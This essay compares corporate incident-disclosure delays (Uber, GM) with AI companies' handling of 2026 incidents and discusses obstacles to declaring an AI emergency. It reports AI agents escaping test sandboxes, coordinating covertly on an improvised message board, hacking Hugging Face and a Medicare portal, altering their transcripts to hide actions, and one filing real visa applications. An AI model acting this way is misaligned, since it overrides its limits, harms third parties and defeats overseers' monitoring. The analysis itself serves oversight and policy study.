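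In October 2016 hackers got in again in much the same way, according to the appeal court ruling in *USA v. Sullivan* (Ninth Circuit, 2025). They downloaded unencrypted data that included the names and driver's licence numbers of about 600,000 people. In total, they took the personal details of 57 million people, according to a news report quoted by Dissent (2025) in *Appellate court upholds sentence for former Uber cyber executive Joe Sullivan*.

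Like many technology companies, Uber had a "bug bounty" scheme that paid outsiders for reporting weaknesses in its software. Sullivan and his colleagues tracked the hackers down and paid them $100,000 through the scheme. In return, the hackers promised to delete the data and signed a non-disclosure agreement, which Sullivan had helped draft. It described the theft as research and did not mention that they had downloaded anything. Sullivan told Uber's chief executive, Travis Kalanick, that the hackers had signed, but he did not tell the general counsel, and he kept approving statements to the FTC that the data was encrypted.

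The hackers promised to delete the data in return for payment, which may have protected customers. But Uber could have obtained that promise without misdescribing the theft or misleading the FTC. Uncertainty doesn't explain Uber's silence either, because by 15 November Sullivan knew that someone had broken in and might have taken data.

The evidence of motive is unusually direct. Sullivan's team noted at the time that he had just testified "on this specific topic" and that the news would "play very badly based on previous assertions". British ministers had a similar problem with beef, since each new precaution could contradict an earlier assurance. Sullivan had more at stake personally because the assurance was his own testimony.

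Uber hired a new chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, in autumn 2017. Sullivan told him about the breach but claimed that the hackers had not downloaded any data. When Khosrowshahi discovered the truth, he fired Sullivan and disclosed the breach in November, about a year after Uber learned of it. The FTC withdrew its acceptance of a settlement with Uber and drew up a stricter one.

### The conviction of Joseph Sullivan

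In 2022 a jury convicted Sullivan of obstructing the FTC's investigation and of misprision of a felony, which means concealing a serious crime he knew about. Business Law Today's *Current Month (March 2025)* (2025) reports that he was sentenced to three years' probation and a $50,000 fine.

Sullivan argued on appeal that the non-disclosure agreement had authorised the hackers' access after the fact, so there was no longer a crime to conceal. The Ninth Circuit rejected this in March 2025, holding that hackers must have permission when they get in. The court reasoned that otherwise thieves could demand authorisation as part of the ransom, and a company could turn an honest researcher into a criminal by withdrawing permission later. It also noted that an agreement meant to legalise the theft would have described it accurately.

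He also argued that he had no personal duty to tell the FTC anything, because any such duty was Uber's. The judges did not decide whether someone in his position commits a crime simply by staying silent. They upheld the conviction because the jury must in any case have found that he caused Uber to break its own duty. The court amended its opinion in November 2025 and refused a rehearing, and the Supreme Court declined to take the case on 29 June 2026 (*Order List*, 2026).

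The obstruction charge depended on a federal investigation being under way, and most companies that suffer a breach are not under one, so the ruling does not impose a general duty on security chiefs to report breaches. But it makes concealment riskier for the person who carries it out. Sullivan got a criminal record, whereas GM's fines came out of shareholders' money. Kalanick, who knew about the agreement with the hackers, faced no charges.

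### Does hiding an attack save money?

Amir, Levi and Livne (2018), in *Do Firms Under-Report Information on Cyber-Attacks?*, tried to estimate how much listed companies hide. They couldn't observe attacks that stayed secret, so they compared attacks that companies announced themselves with attacks that outsiders revealed later. They took a company's silence in the second group as a sign of withholding. Share prices fell by about 3.6% in the month when outsiders revealed an attack and by about 0.7% when the company announced it.

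Managers have most reason to hide the worst attacks, and Amir and colleagues think that is what they did, so the hidden attacks would probably have caused larger losses however the news came out. Some of the 3.6% may be a penalty for the secrecy itself, but that penalty can't be separated in these data from the damage done by the attack. The comparison therefore doesn't show that the companies in the second group would have saved money by being open.

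The study also leaves out attacks that stayed secret, which cost companies nothing on the stock market. Suppose disclosing an attack would cost 0.7% of a company's value and being found out would cost 3.6%. Hiding the attack then costs less, on average, if the chance of discovery is below about 19%. If the attack is so serious that disclosing it would cost 3%, that threshold rises to about 83%. Managers who expected outsiders to find few attacks could have been right to keep quiet, if they considered only the share price and ignored their customers.

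Amir and colleagues estimated that managers tend to disclose a cyberattack when investors already think there is about a 40% chance that one has occurred. Similarly, governments in Laxminarayan and Malani's model report an outbreak when suspicion has already caused much of the loss they hoped to avoid.

Carmakers may also time recall announcements to limit the fall in their share price. *Hiding in the Herd* (Mukherjee, Ball and colleagues, 2022) examined 3,117 US car recalls from 1966 to 2013. About 73% came in clusters, in which one company's recall was soon followed by others. The first company's share price fell up to 67% more than those of the companies that followed, which gave companies a reason to wait for a rival to go first.

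Recalls can also cluster for innocent reasons. Several carmakers may use the same faulty part, or one scandal may lead every company to check its files. GM had both innocent and strategic reasons for the 39 recalls it announced between January and mid-June 2014. It was reviewing old safety complaints, and another recall could do little more harm to its reputation.

### Deadlines that start when the company decides

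In July 2023 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, adopted a rule to speed up disclosure of cyberattacks. A listed company must disclose a cyber incident within four business days of judging it "material", which roughly means that a reasonable investor would probably think it important. The attorney general can allow more time if disclosure would seriously threaten national security or public safety.

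The SEC's four-day deadline for disclosing a breach starts when the company judges the breach material, not when the attack happens or is discovered. A company that discovers a theft in March and decides in May that it was material can still meet the deadline. The SEC tried to prevent this by requiring companies to make the judgement "without unreasonable delay", and gave the example of a board committee that deliberately puts off its meeting. But working out what thieves took can legitimately take weeks, and outsiders can't easily tell a thorough investigation from a needlessly slow one.

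GM's five-day deadline had the same weakness, because the five days began only when the company decided that a defect was related to safety. An engineer who wrote "does not perform to design" had not yet made that decision. In the consent order, NHTSA barred GM from delaying a recall meeting just because the company had not yet found the exact cause of a defect or a way to fix it.

There are good reasons to leave companies some judgement about when to disclose a breach. If they had to disclose at the first sign of an intruder, they would announce many trivial incidents and might alert attackers still inside the network. But discretion also gives managers an opportunity to profit. Amir, Levi and Livne (2019) found significant insider trading before withheld attacks became public. Managers were less likely to trade this way where state law clearly required them to report an attack than where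 the decision was largely their own.

The SEC's rule would not have forced Uber to disclose its breach in 2016, because its shares were not yet listed. The rule is also designed to protect investors rather than the people whose data is stolen. A very large company could lose thousands of customers' records, reasonably conclude that its investors would not care, and so not have to disclose the loss under the rule.

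## How quickly have AI companies disclosed their own incidents?

In 2016 Uber hid a break-in by outsiders. In 2026 OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, had to decide what to tell people after some of the AI models it was testing got into other organisations' computers without being told to. The models were working as agents, carrying out long tasks by themselves. Google and Anthropic, two other frontier developers (companies that train the most capable AI models), also had incidents to report that year.

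In most of these cases, critics complained that the company took too long, but they did not always measure the delay from the same starting point. How quickly a company detects an event depends mostly on how well it monitors its agents, while how soon it then tells the people affected, or the public, depends mostly on its managers' decisions. The dates below come from OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face incident, Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), Fischer and Presta's *AI Goes Off Script* (2026) and Hoefer's *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (2026). A dash means these accounts give no date.

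| Incident in 2026 | Event to detection | Detection to telling those affected | Detection to telling the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face | 9 days (11 to 20 July) | Same day | 1 day |
| OpenAI agent breaks into Australia's Medicare statistics portal | Up to 54 days (19 June to 12 August) | At least 29 days (10 September) | About six weeks |
| Google's Gemini hacks three companies | – | – | Nearly two months |
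| Anthropic model sends police a false tip | About two months (July to late September) | A week or two (early October) | A week or two |
| Anthropic model files visa applications | – | – | Public in October, after filings in May and August |

### Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a website where developers share AI models and data. Between 11 and 13 July, OpenAI's agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. The agents were supposed to be taking a test of hacking skill without internet access. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that someone had broken in. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether its own data was safe.

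On 19 July a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity inside OpenAI's network. The next day staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that OpenAI's agents had stored, contacted Hugging Face, and learned that it had already replaced two of them after the attack. OpenAI told Hugging Face that its own agents were probably responsible, and told the public on 21 July.

OpenAI disclosed its incident much faster than General Motors or Uber disclosed theirs, but it had little to gain by waiting. The break-in was already public, and Hugging Face had found the name of an OpenAI server in its own evidence. OpenAI's promptness is therefore weak evidence of how it would handle an incident that nobody else had noticed.

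Nine days may also understate the time before detection, because OpenAI's staff had seen signs of trouble much earlier. In late May, an internal team noticed agents leaving messages for one another and reaching the internet when they weren't allowed to. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert, which responders traced to agents using an improvised message board to move through OpenAI's network. The on-call staff decided the test did not have to stop, as Sabin reports in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (2026).

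On 5 July, after the agents' traffic knocked out a server, responders discovered that agents had taken administrator-level control of it. OpenAI took the server offline and blocked the weaknesses it knew about. The next day, it told the software's maker about a flaw. It restarted the tests on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet by 8 July.

OpenAI took 24 days from 27 June to tell the public that its agents were breaking out of their limits. The delay was partly a failure of internal communication. OpenAI writes that in early July the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the message board or see its importance, although other responders had identified it more than a week earlier. But OpenAI also chose to let the test continue in June, and its report does not explain why. The most innocent explanation is that the test was meant to make models attack software,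 so signs of an attack may have looked normal. OpenAI concedes that "with the benefit of hindsight" some of the signals could have led to an earlier response.

It's harder to say whether OpenAI had anything to tell outsiders in June. On 26 May, agents in an unrelated experiment used six Hugging Face users' credentials, which were exposed on the internet, to set up a repository on the site. Hugging Face would presumably have wanted to know about this. But OpenAI's report doesn't establish that anyone at the company noticed it at the time, and OpenAI has found no evidence connecting the incident to the July attack.

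### What METR could check

OpenAI invited two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, to examine the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that roughly 1,200 agents posted more than 70,000 messages and files to the message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices and had about 1,300 complete records of agents' actions and reasoning. METR took no payment but accepted around $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models for the work.

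METR's investigation is good independent evidence of what the agents did between 7 and 13 July, but it can't establish how OpenAI handled the warnings. OpenAI limited the scope to events from 26 June to 13 July and excluded its own investigation and repair plans. It could also remove any non-public information, although METR states that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions. METR stands by its findings, but acknowledges in a footnote that its wish not to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future affected some drafting and redaction decisions.

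We therefore rely on OpenAI's own account for the dates on which its staff learned things. The dates are fairly believable, because a company trying to look good would be unlikely to invent the missed warnings of May and June. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, points out that the account omits the exact instructions OpenAI's researchers had given the agents.

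OpenAI was much more willing to stop work after the attack than before it. It halted the hacking test on 20 July and had stopped all work on the model mainly responsible by 25 July. In August it paused some other work on its models and delayed the release of a new one, Astra, while it reviewed its safety practices. Stopping a single test on 27 June would almost certainly have disrupted its work far less.

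### Medicare's statistics portal

The Medicare case is the best test of OpenAI's willingness to disclose, because the Australian government did not know about the incident. Early on 19 June, Australian time, an OpenAI agent asked to research medical spending got into a web portal that publishes statistics about Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and retrieved both public and non-public data. OpenAI later told the government that it had found no evidence of access to patients' records or personal information.

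OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after a review of billions of past agent runs. It emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, on 10 September. The email went to an address where the public can report security weaknesses, and nobody read it until the next afternoon.

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese publicly criticised the delay, and Fortune's *'Expressed my disappointment'* (2026) puts it at nearly three months. As far as the documents show, OpenAI did not know about the break-in for about two-thirds of that time, then chose to wait the remaining 29 days. The split is slightly uncertain because 12 August is only the date by which OpenAI had logged the incident. Its staff may have found the break-in earlier, in which case they waited longer.

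Those 29 days mattered even though no patient data seems to have leaked. According to OpenAI's email, its agent had found a way to run commands on the server without an account or password. Services Australia's staff could still confirm the weakness on 15 September, so for more than a month after OpenAI knew about it, anyone else who found it could probably have got in too. OpenAI had moved faster in July, when it told a software company about a flaw within a day of discovering the damage. But that flaw was in a product OpenAI was using, and reporting it did not mean admitting to breaking into a government system.

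OpenAI may have chosen the inbox in good faith, since security engineers normally use that kind of address to report a weakness in a stranger's website, though a company of its size could also have telephoned someone. The email did disclose that an OpenAI model had been inside the server, but it called the matter a "security vulnerability", which made an intrusion by OpenAI's agent look like another tip from the public.

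Australia was responsible for some of the later delay. After the email arrived, the news took nine days to reach the prime minister's office, the national cyber security coordinator and the country's AI Safety Institute. Emails and texts tabled in parliament in November show government staff worrying that OpenAI would announce the breach before they were ready. By then, both the government and OpenAI had reasons to control the timing of the announcement.

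### Google and Anthropic

Much less is on record about Google. Fischer and Presta write that its Gemini model hacked three companies while an outside laboratory was testing it, and that Google waited nearly two months to tell the public and did so only because *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment. Google may have told the three companies sooner, and the laboratory could arguably have disclosed the incident instead. Even so, confirming an incident only when a newspaper already has the story is not really voluntary disclosure. The delay in telling the public looks more like a choice here than in the other cases.

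In July, an Anthropic model sent the Philadelphia police a false tip during testing. Anthropic noticed in late September and notified the department in early October. The police complained of a roughly two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip. Nearly all of that time passed before anyone at Anthropic knew about it, so the company's monitoring deserves more criticism than its candour.

Another Anthropic model was supposed to practise on a copy of a US visa form. The copy failed to load, so the model found the real form on the State Department's website and submitted that instead. It filed 20 incomplete applications in May and August. The department processed none of them, and Anthropic itself reported the episode to the government. The accounts don't include the date Anthropic found out, so it is unclear how much of the delay came before the discovery and how much came after. But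 the model was still filing applications in August, which suggests that nobody had caught the ones from May.

Like car recalls, the AI companies' disclosures clustered. In the weeks after OpenAI's announcement in July, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their models had hacked real systems during tests. The simplest explanation is that the news made managers search their records. OpenAI found the Medicare break-in through such a search.

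### The case for finishing the investigation first

OpenAI said it delayed telling the government about the Medicare incident because it wanted to complete its internal investigation first. It later apologised and admitted it should have shared preliminary findings sooner, as Fischer and Presta report.

The original reason for waiting was sensible. An agent's transcript can be extremely long, and METR had so many to read that it relied heavily on AI agents that were often unreliable. METR also found that agents had altered about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, all in small ways, to disguise what they had done. A company that reported every suspicious transcript immediately would raise many false alarms, and the agencies receiving them would soon pay less attention.

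Early accounts also contain mistakes. Hugging Face's notice of 16 July reported access to a limited set of internal data. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* describes how Hugging Face added findings about customers' content later that month, then corrected its account of how long the attack lasted and which outside parties were involved. OpenAI revised its view of the incident's basic nature, explaining in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* that it first saw the incident mainly as a security problem and only later understood that its models had turned to improper strategies to solve hard tasks.

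But Hugging Face's mistakes did little apparent harm, and its early notice was useful. OpenAI's staff already knew about the break-in when they found the credentials on 20 July, so they had a good idea whom to ask. If Hugging Face had waited until it had fully reconstructed the attack, the two companies might have spent longer investigating it separately.

The case for delaying a public announcement is also much stronger than the case for delaying notice to the victim. Announcing a weakness before it is repaired can help other attackers, which is a good reason to hold back a press release but also to tell the owner immediately, since only the owner can make the repair. In August, OpenAI could have sent Services Australia a few sentences marked as preliminary. According to The Decoder, METR has suggested that narrower initial investigations could give the public basic facts sooner.

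### Why the law seldom applied

Most of these disclosures were voluntary or close to it. Merken and Scarcella (2026), in *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*, found that American law imposes no general duty on AI developers to report dangerous behaviour by their models that has not yet caused concrete harm. All 50 states require companies to notify people whose personal data has leaked, but most of the reported AI break-ins exposed no personal data. The SEC's rule for listed companies added little, because Anthropic filed for its planned listing only in October 2026, and the hacking of three companies would probably not be a material loss to a business as large as Google.

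Lawmakers have written rules specifically for AI, with short deadlines.

| Rule | Status | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | 15 days for a "critical safety incident"; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315 | In force from the start of 2027 | 72 hours |
| EU AI Act | In force for the most powerful general-purpose models | "Serious incidents" without undue delay |
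| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary, but a way to show compliance with the Act | 2 days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach |

The difficulty is that California defines "critical safety incident" narrowly, and New York and Illinois use essentially the same definition. Fischer and Presta conclude that no AI break-out so far has clearly qualified. The lawmakers were thinking about catastrophes, which Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, 2026) take to mean at least dozens of casualties or billions of dollars of damage. A false police tip falls far below that threshold.

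If the definitions had covered all of these incidents, OpenAI would have met every deadline in the Hugging Face case but missed both the 15-day and the 72-hour limits by a wide margin in the Medicare case. Anthropic's notice to the Philadelphia police might have met California's deadline but missed New York's. A broader definition would therefore have made a real difference in at least one case, but it would not have led to any reports during the weeks before OpenAI and Anthropic noticed what their agents had done.

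OpenAI reported the Hugging Face attack to the EU's AI Office, which found the report insufficient and began looking into the incident. It's disputed whether OpenAI had to report it. The AI Act's definition of a serious incident covers death or injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. Stolen code and credentials don't fit easily under any of these. The European Commission's guidelines include cybersecurity breaches, but they are not binding. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, adds that Europe's rules may not cover the model OpenAI mainly blames, a research prototype it never intended to release.

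Under the Code of Practice, reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. This makes reporting less risky for companies in doubtful cases, though journalists or customers may still infer wrongdoing from a report.

### Control incidents and near misses

In October 2026 a White House task force told AI developers that they must immediately disclose incidents involving their models. A few weeks earlier Merken and Scarcella had found no general law requiring such disclosure, so it is doubtful that the task force's demand has much force. Later in October the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published voluntary guidance that fits the incidents of 2026 far better than the state laws do.

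The guidance defines a control incident as one in which an AI agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits its operator set on the task or the measures that keep it under human oversight, whether or not anyone outside the company is harmed. Unlike an ordinary cyberattack, which targets a computer system, a control incident is caused by the AI system itself. An event can be both, as at Hugging Face. Events in which an outsider tricked the agent into misbehaving do not count, because the agencies wanted to separate sabotage from cases where an agent crosses a boundary unprompted.

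Under the guidance, a near miss is an event that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident but did not become one. The agencies offer channels for reporting both control incidents and near misses. They also ask companies to preserve evidence, keep logs that are hard to tamper with, and strengthen their controls before restarting a system. The altered transcripts that METR found show why logs need to be hard to tamper with.

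These definitions would have covered events in the Hugging Face affair that took place before Hugging Face was involved. On 8 May an OpenAI agent tried and failed to get past the block on its internet access, which looks like a near miss. By late May other agents had got past it, which looks like a control incident even though OpenAI has not linked it to any harm outside the company. If OpenAI had followed such guidance in the spring, federal officials could have heard about its containment problem more than a month before the attack.

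They could have heard, but the guidance would not have guaranteed it, because reporting is voluntary and somebody still has to decide that an agent's actions were "significant". On 27 June, that person would probably have been one of the on-call staff who saw no need to stop the test.

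## What would discourage anyone from declaring an AI emergency?

On 27 June 2026, OpenAI's on-call staff had to decide only whether to stop one test. Declaring an AI incident an international emergency would be a much bigger decision, and an online essay, *the need for crisis preparedness as an arm of ai governance*, asks who would make it. The head of WHO does so for disease outbreaks. Nobody has that role for AI, so the decision would fall to companies and governments that have a good deal to lose.

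### What would an AI emergency be?

The most discussed possibility is loss of control. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), a report for the research organisation RAND, defines it as human oversight failing to adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI, with unintended and potentially catastrophic results. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) uses a stricter definition, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. The break-in at Hugging Face might just meet RAND's definition, but it doesn't meet the stricter one because OpenAI could stop its agents by halting a test. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) treats loss of control as a matter of degree.

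An AI emergency could also be a mass attack in which someone uses AI to design a pathogen or disable a power grid. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) lists biological and cyber attacks among the four most severe types of AI threat, along with loss of control and the concentration of power. Officials would probably declare an emergency over such an attack under ordinary health or disaster law, whether or not they knew the attacker had used AI.

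The vaguest possible emergency is one in which AI systems begin improving their successors faster than people can check the results. It might involve only a rate of progress that somebody considers too fast, with no victims or incident.

### Who could declare one now?

A company can stop its own models and warn others, but its announcement would be an acknowledgement and would release no public powers.

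The White House's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, adopted its charter on 15 October 2026 and has 120 days to work out how the government should handle AI (Gold, 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*). One of its leaders is building a system for companies to report breaches and other problems, but the task force discussed no new laws or rules at its first meeting (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

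Only the president can formally declare a national emergency in the United States. Donald Trump declared one in August 2026 to protect the electricity grid, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Declares a National Emergency* (2026), which suggests that a president can use the power to prevent damage as well as to respond to it. It is less clear what a declaration about AI would achieve. Trump has said that existing laws are enough, including the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that gives the president influence over private industry. *Powerful Cold War-era tool Trump could use in an AI emergency* (Phillips, 2026) notes that nobody has tested such laws against the most capable AI models and that the act was due to expire in December.

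Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to restrict a general-purpose AI model's access to the EU market, The Next Web reported that month. This power could take a dangerous product off sale in Europe, but it would not stop a company from training the model in California.

China's formal plans for an AI emergency go further than any other country's. Its national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics, according to *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025). Beijing could therefore declare an AI emergency at home, but it has no authority over data centres in other countries, and foreign governments might suspect its motives if it warned about an American model.

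### What a company would lose

A company that announced it had lost control of a model would be admitting a fault in its main product. It would probably have to withdraw the model, and would lose revenue as customers moved to a competitor. For Anthropic, an alarm just before its planned stock market listing could also lower the share price or stop the listing.

Another deterrent is that rivals may keep training. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, argues that companies leave preparing for failures to one another because the company that prepares bears the costs while the benefits are spread widely. Suppose five developers are equally advanced and equally likely to cause a disaster. If one stops for a month, it removes at most a fifth of that month's danger but loses a whole month of work. Mengesha adds that companies resist written triggers because vagueness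 gives them more room to bargain with regulators and competitors.

Companies sometimes accept these costs. OpenAI paused some of its most advanced work twice in 2026, but it set the terms itself, and neither pause lasted longer than about two weeks. Declaring an emergency would let someone else decide when work could resume.

Disclosure may also lead to investigations. In October 2026 the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic over possible violations of consumer protection law. CBS News reported that it wanted documents on safety incidents, among other things. Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives, Axios reported, and Anthropic said the investigation could be costly and change how it designs its models. In December, Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the European Commission planned to open formal cases against both companies, which had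 disclosed that their agents escaped from tests and hacked other systems.

Hiding a break-in has its own risks, though a manager could easily conclude from this that it is safer to say nothing. The investigators are presumably interested in the hacking as well as the announcements, and they would ask harder questions of a company they caught hiding a break-in. Uber's settlement with the FTC became stricter after the agency learned of a breach the company had concealed. However, a company faces these consequences only if someone discovers the concealment.

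The American arrangements make this worse. The FTC's chairman helps lead the White House task force (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*), so a company that sends the task force an early warning may be informing the head of an agency that is investigating it. The task force's warning against "delayed notification", quoted by Stan, gives companies a reason to report quickly but specifies no penalty for being late.

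### Staff who might speak first

The first people to recognise an AI emergency would probably be researchers inside a company, and they could lose their jobs. On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". In *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the Associated Press reports that the company's investigation found they had broken policies on handling sensitive information. OpenAI said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

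The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, the outside group that had examined the Hugging Face attack. Korbak said that talking to METR was part of the job.

Outsiders can't judge between these accounts without seeing the messages. A company that works on hacking tools has good reason to control sensitive information, even when the recipient is an evaluator it trusts. OpenAI also signed an agreement in November that gave METR more access, which suggests that it didn't object to METR itself. But a company can easily use rules about sensitive information to punish an employee who embarrasses it, and OpenAI was judging its own case.

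The dismissals could discourage other staff from raising concerns, whoever is right in the dispute. In a letter, the three said they feared that the company's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety. They had an interest in saying so, but their fear is reasonable. A researcher who finds something worrying in a model's records now knows that three colleagues lost their jobs in a dispute that involved contact with an outside evaluator, and may wait for a manager's approval. Somani and colleagues had recommended disclosure channels and whistleblower protection at AI companies more than a year earlier.

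### What a government would lose

A government that declared an AI emergency might start a financial crisis. In November 2026 the Bank of England warned that borrowing for AI was adding to the risks in the global financial system, Reuters reported, with the largest cloud companies on track to issue over $300 billion of bonds that year. Share prices also depended on investors' expectations of profits from AI. An official announcement that the technology was out of control would immediately undermine those expectations.

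Insurance could spread the damage further. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) estimates that in the worst case, an AI catastrophe with about $100 billion of direct damage could erase several trillion dollars of economic output, partly because insurers might suddenly withdraw cover, as they did for terrorism after the attacks of 11 September 2001. More than 80% of business deployments depend on three providers of AI models, so one fault could affect many customers at once. The estimate is for a catastrophe, not a warning, and several contributors work for insurers that want to sell AI cover. A finance minister might still fear that declaring an emergency would have a similar effect.

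The response could also do enormous harm. Gruetzemacher sorts measures against a hostile AI system into three classes. The mildest includes closer monitoring and isolating particular machines, and the next includes shutting down networks and cutting off computing power. The most drastic is to shut down critical infrastructure, including electricity, and accept catastrophic damage to prevent something worse. No leader would authorise that on suspicion alone. Gruetzemacher argues that governments should make food, medicine and power supplies sturdier beforehand, partly because leaders who expect to survive a shutdown are more likely to order one in time.

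In Laxminarayan and Malani's terms, an alarm would have a very high immediate cost but might reduce risk only slightly, because nobody knows whether containment would work. A government could keep quiet for those reasons even if it cared a great deal about its people.

Armed forces also rely on AI. According to Newsweek and The Next Web, the American military used Palantir's Maven system, which reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude, to help strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours during the war with Iran in early 2026. A defence ministry that depends on a model will not want to hear that the model is unsafe, especially during a war.

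Fear of helping a rival country would also discourage a declaration. If Washington stopped its developers from training new models, Chinese companies could use the time to catch up. Beijing has the same worry about American companies, so both governments could keep racing even if neither wanted to. American officials also disagree among themselves about AI. *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026) describes Cabinet factions that are "fiercely divided," and *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president prefers working with AI companies to regulating them. An administration that has promoted its partnership with the companies would be embarrassed to declare that the partnership had failed.

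### Why AI is harder than a reactor or a virus

At Fukushima, investigators could later show when the readings had passed TEPCO's threshold for a core melt. AI developers also publish thresholds for dangerous abilities that should lead to stronger safeguards. Mengesha and colleagues point out that these thresholds differ a lot between companies and that there is no reliable way to confirm that a model has crossed one. Somani and colleagues found no clear threshold at which a loss of control should trigger an emergency response.

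Disagreement over a threshold can stop people from acting even when everyone wants to avoid the disaster. Mengesha cites experiments in which players contribute to a common fund to prevent a shared loss. When they don't know how much is needed, contributions collapse, because each player doubts that the others will give enough.

The company also holds most of the evidence. Fallout and infected travellers cross borders, but a model that misbehaves on its developer's servers leaves no trace elsewhere unless it breaks into another system. Outsiders may therefore never become suspicious enough to make silence pointless. External auditors could change this. Six companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, agreed to hire them by 31 December 2026, but Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the pledges are voluntary and set no deadline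 for the auditors to finish.

Even the company may be unsure what its evidence means. Somani and colleagues warn that models may behave differently in tests than in ordinary use. Mengesha gives the example of a model that copies itself out of its developer's computers but then fails to improve itself, which leaves everyone unsure whether the danger has passed.

The greatest difficulty may be that some harm has no starting point. In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) developed eight criteria for deciding when an AI incident needs an international response and applied them to ten real and constructed cases. Five cases qualified for escalation, two for a lower-level alert and three for no response. The criteria worked well for sudden and severe events, such as a state-sponsored cyberattack, but a case in which an autonomous agent pursued its own strategy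 qualified only for an alert.

Gradual harm was harder to handle. OpenAI has estimated that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, around 500,000 people, show possible signs of psychosis, mania or suicidal thinking. No single conversation would justify declaring an emergency. If the total did, officials would have grounds to declare one every week and would soon ignore them. Gomez and colleagues suggest watching for abnormal changes in the rate of harm, which would help but requires companies to count the same things in the same way.

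Gomez and colleagues also found that European and Californian rules mostly require harm to have occurred already. Under California's law, for example, the theft of a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, counts as a critical safety incident only if it leads to death, injury or property damage. The company would see the theft, but the damage might happen months later in another country. Their test is limited because they designed the criteria themselves and worked through the cases on paper, but their reading of the laws doesn't depend on it.

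Governments' planning methods can leave out dangers like these. Britain's national risk assessment excludes new risks expected more than two years ahead or judged less likely than 1 in 100,000 a year, according to Mengesha and colleagues. When a technology has no record of disasters, officials can justify almost any estimate of the likelihood, so those who prefer not to plan for a danger can usually find grounds to exclude it.

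### What a month's delay could cost

Delay matters more if AI research speeds up. If research runs k times as fast as it does today, a delay of d days allows as much progress as k × d days would at the present rate. With k = 10, a 30-day delay allows 300 days' worth of present-day progress. The table applies the same calculation to other periods.

| Period | Days (k = 1) | k = 3 | k = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
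| OpenAI's security alert of 27 June 2026 to its public announcement | 24 | 72 | 240 |
| A month | 30 | 90 | 300 |
| The White House task force's window | 120 | 360 | 1,200 |

If research moved at ten times today's speed, the task force would finish after more than three years' worth of progress at today's pace, and its report might describe models that nobody used any more. The calculation also assumes that the speed of research stays constant. If research started at ten times today's speed and doubled its pace over the month, a 30-day delay would equal about 433 days of progress at today's pace, rather than 300.

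The reason to expect a large k is the intelligence-explosion argument, which the mathematician I. J. Good made in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Designing machines is an intellectual task, so a machine that surpassed people at every intellectual task could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. In the modern version of the argument, AI systems take over AI research and their discoveries produce stronger systems, which make discoveries faster.

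Doubters mostly reply that AI can't speed up every part of research. Experiments need chips and time, and new ideas get harder to find once the easy ones are used up. Suppose AI makes 90% of the work 100 times faster and the other 10% takes as long as before. The whole process then takes 0.1 + 0.9/100 = 0.109 of the original time, so the overall speedup, k, is only about 9. If half the work can't be sped up, k stays below 2 however good the AI becomes. Supporters answer that better systems would also find ways to learn more from each experiment, which would shrink the slow part.

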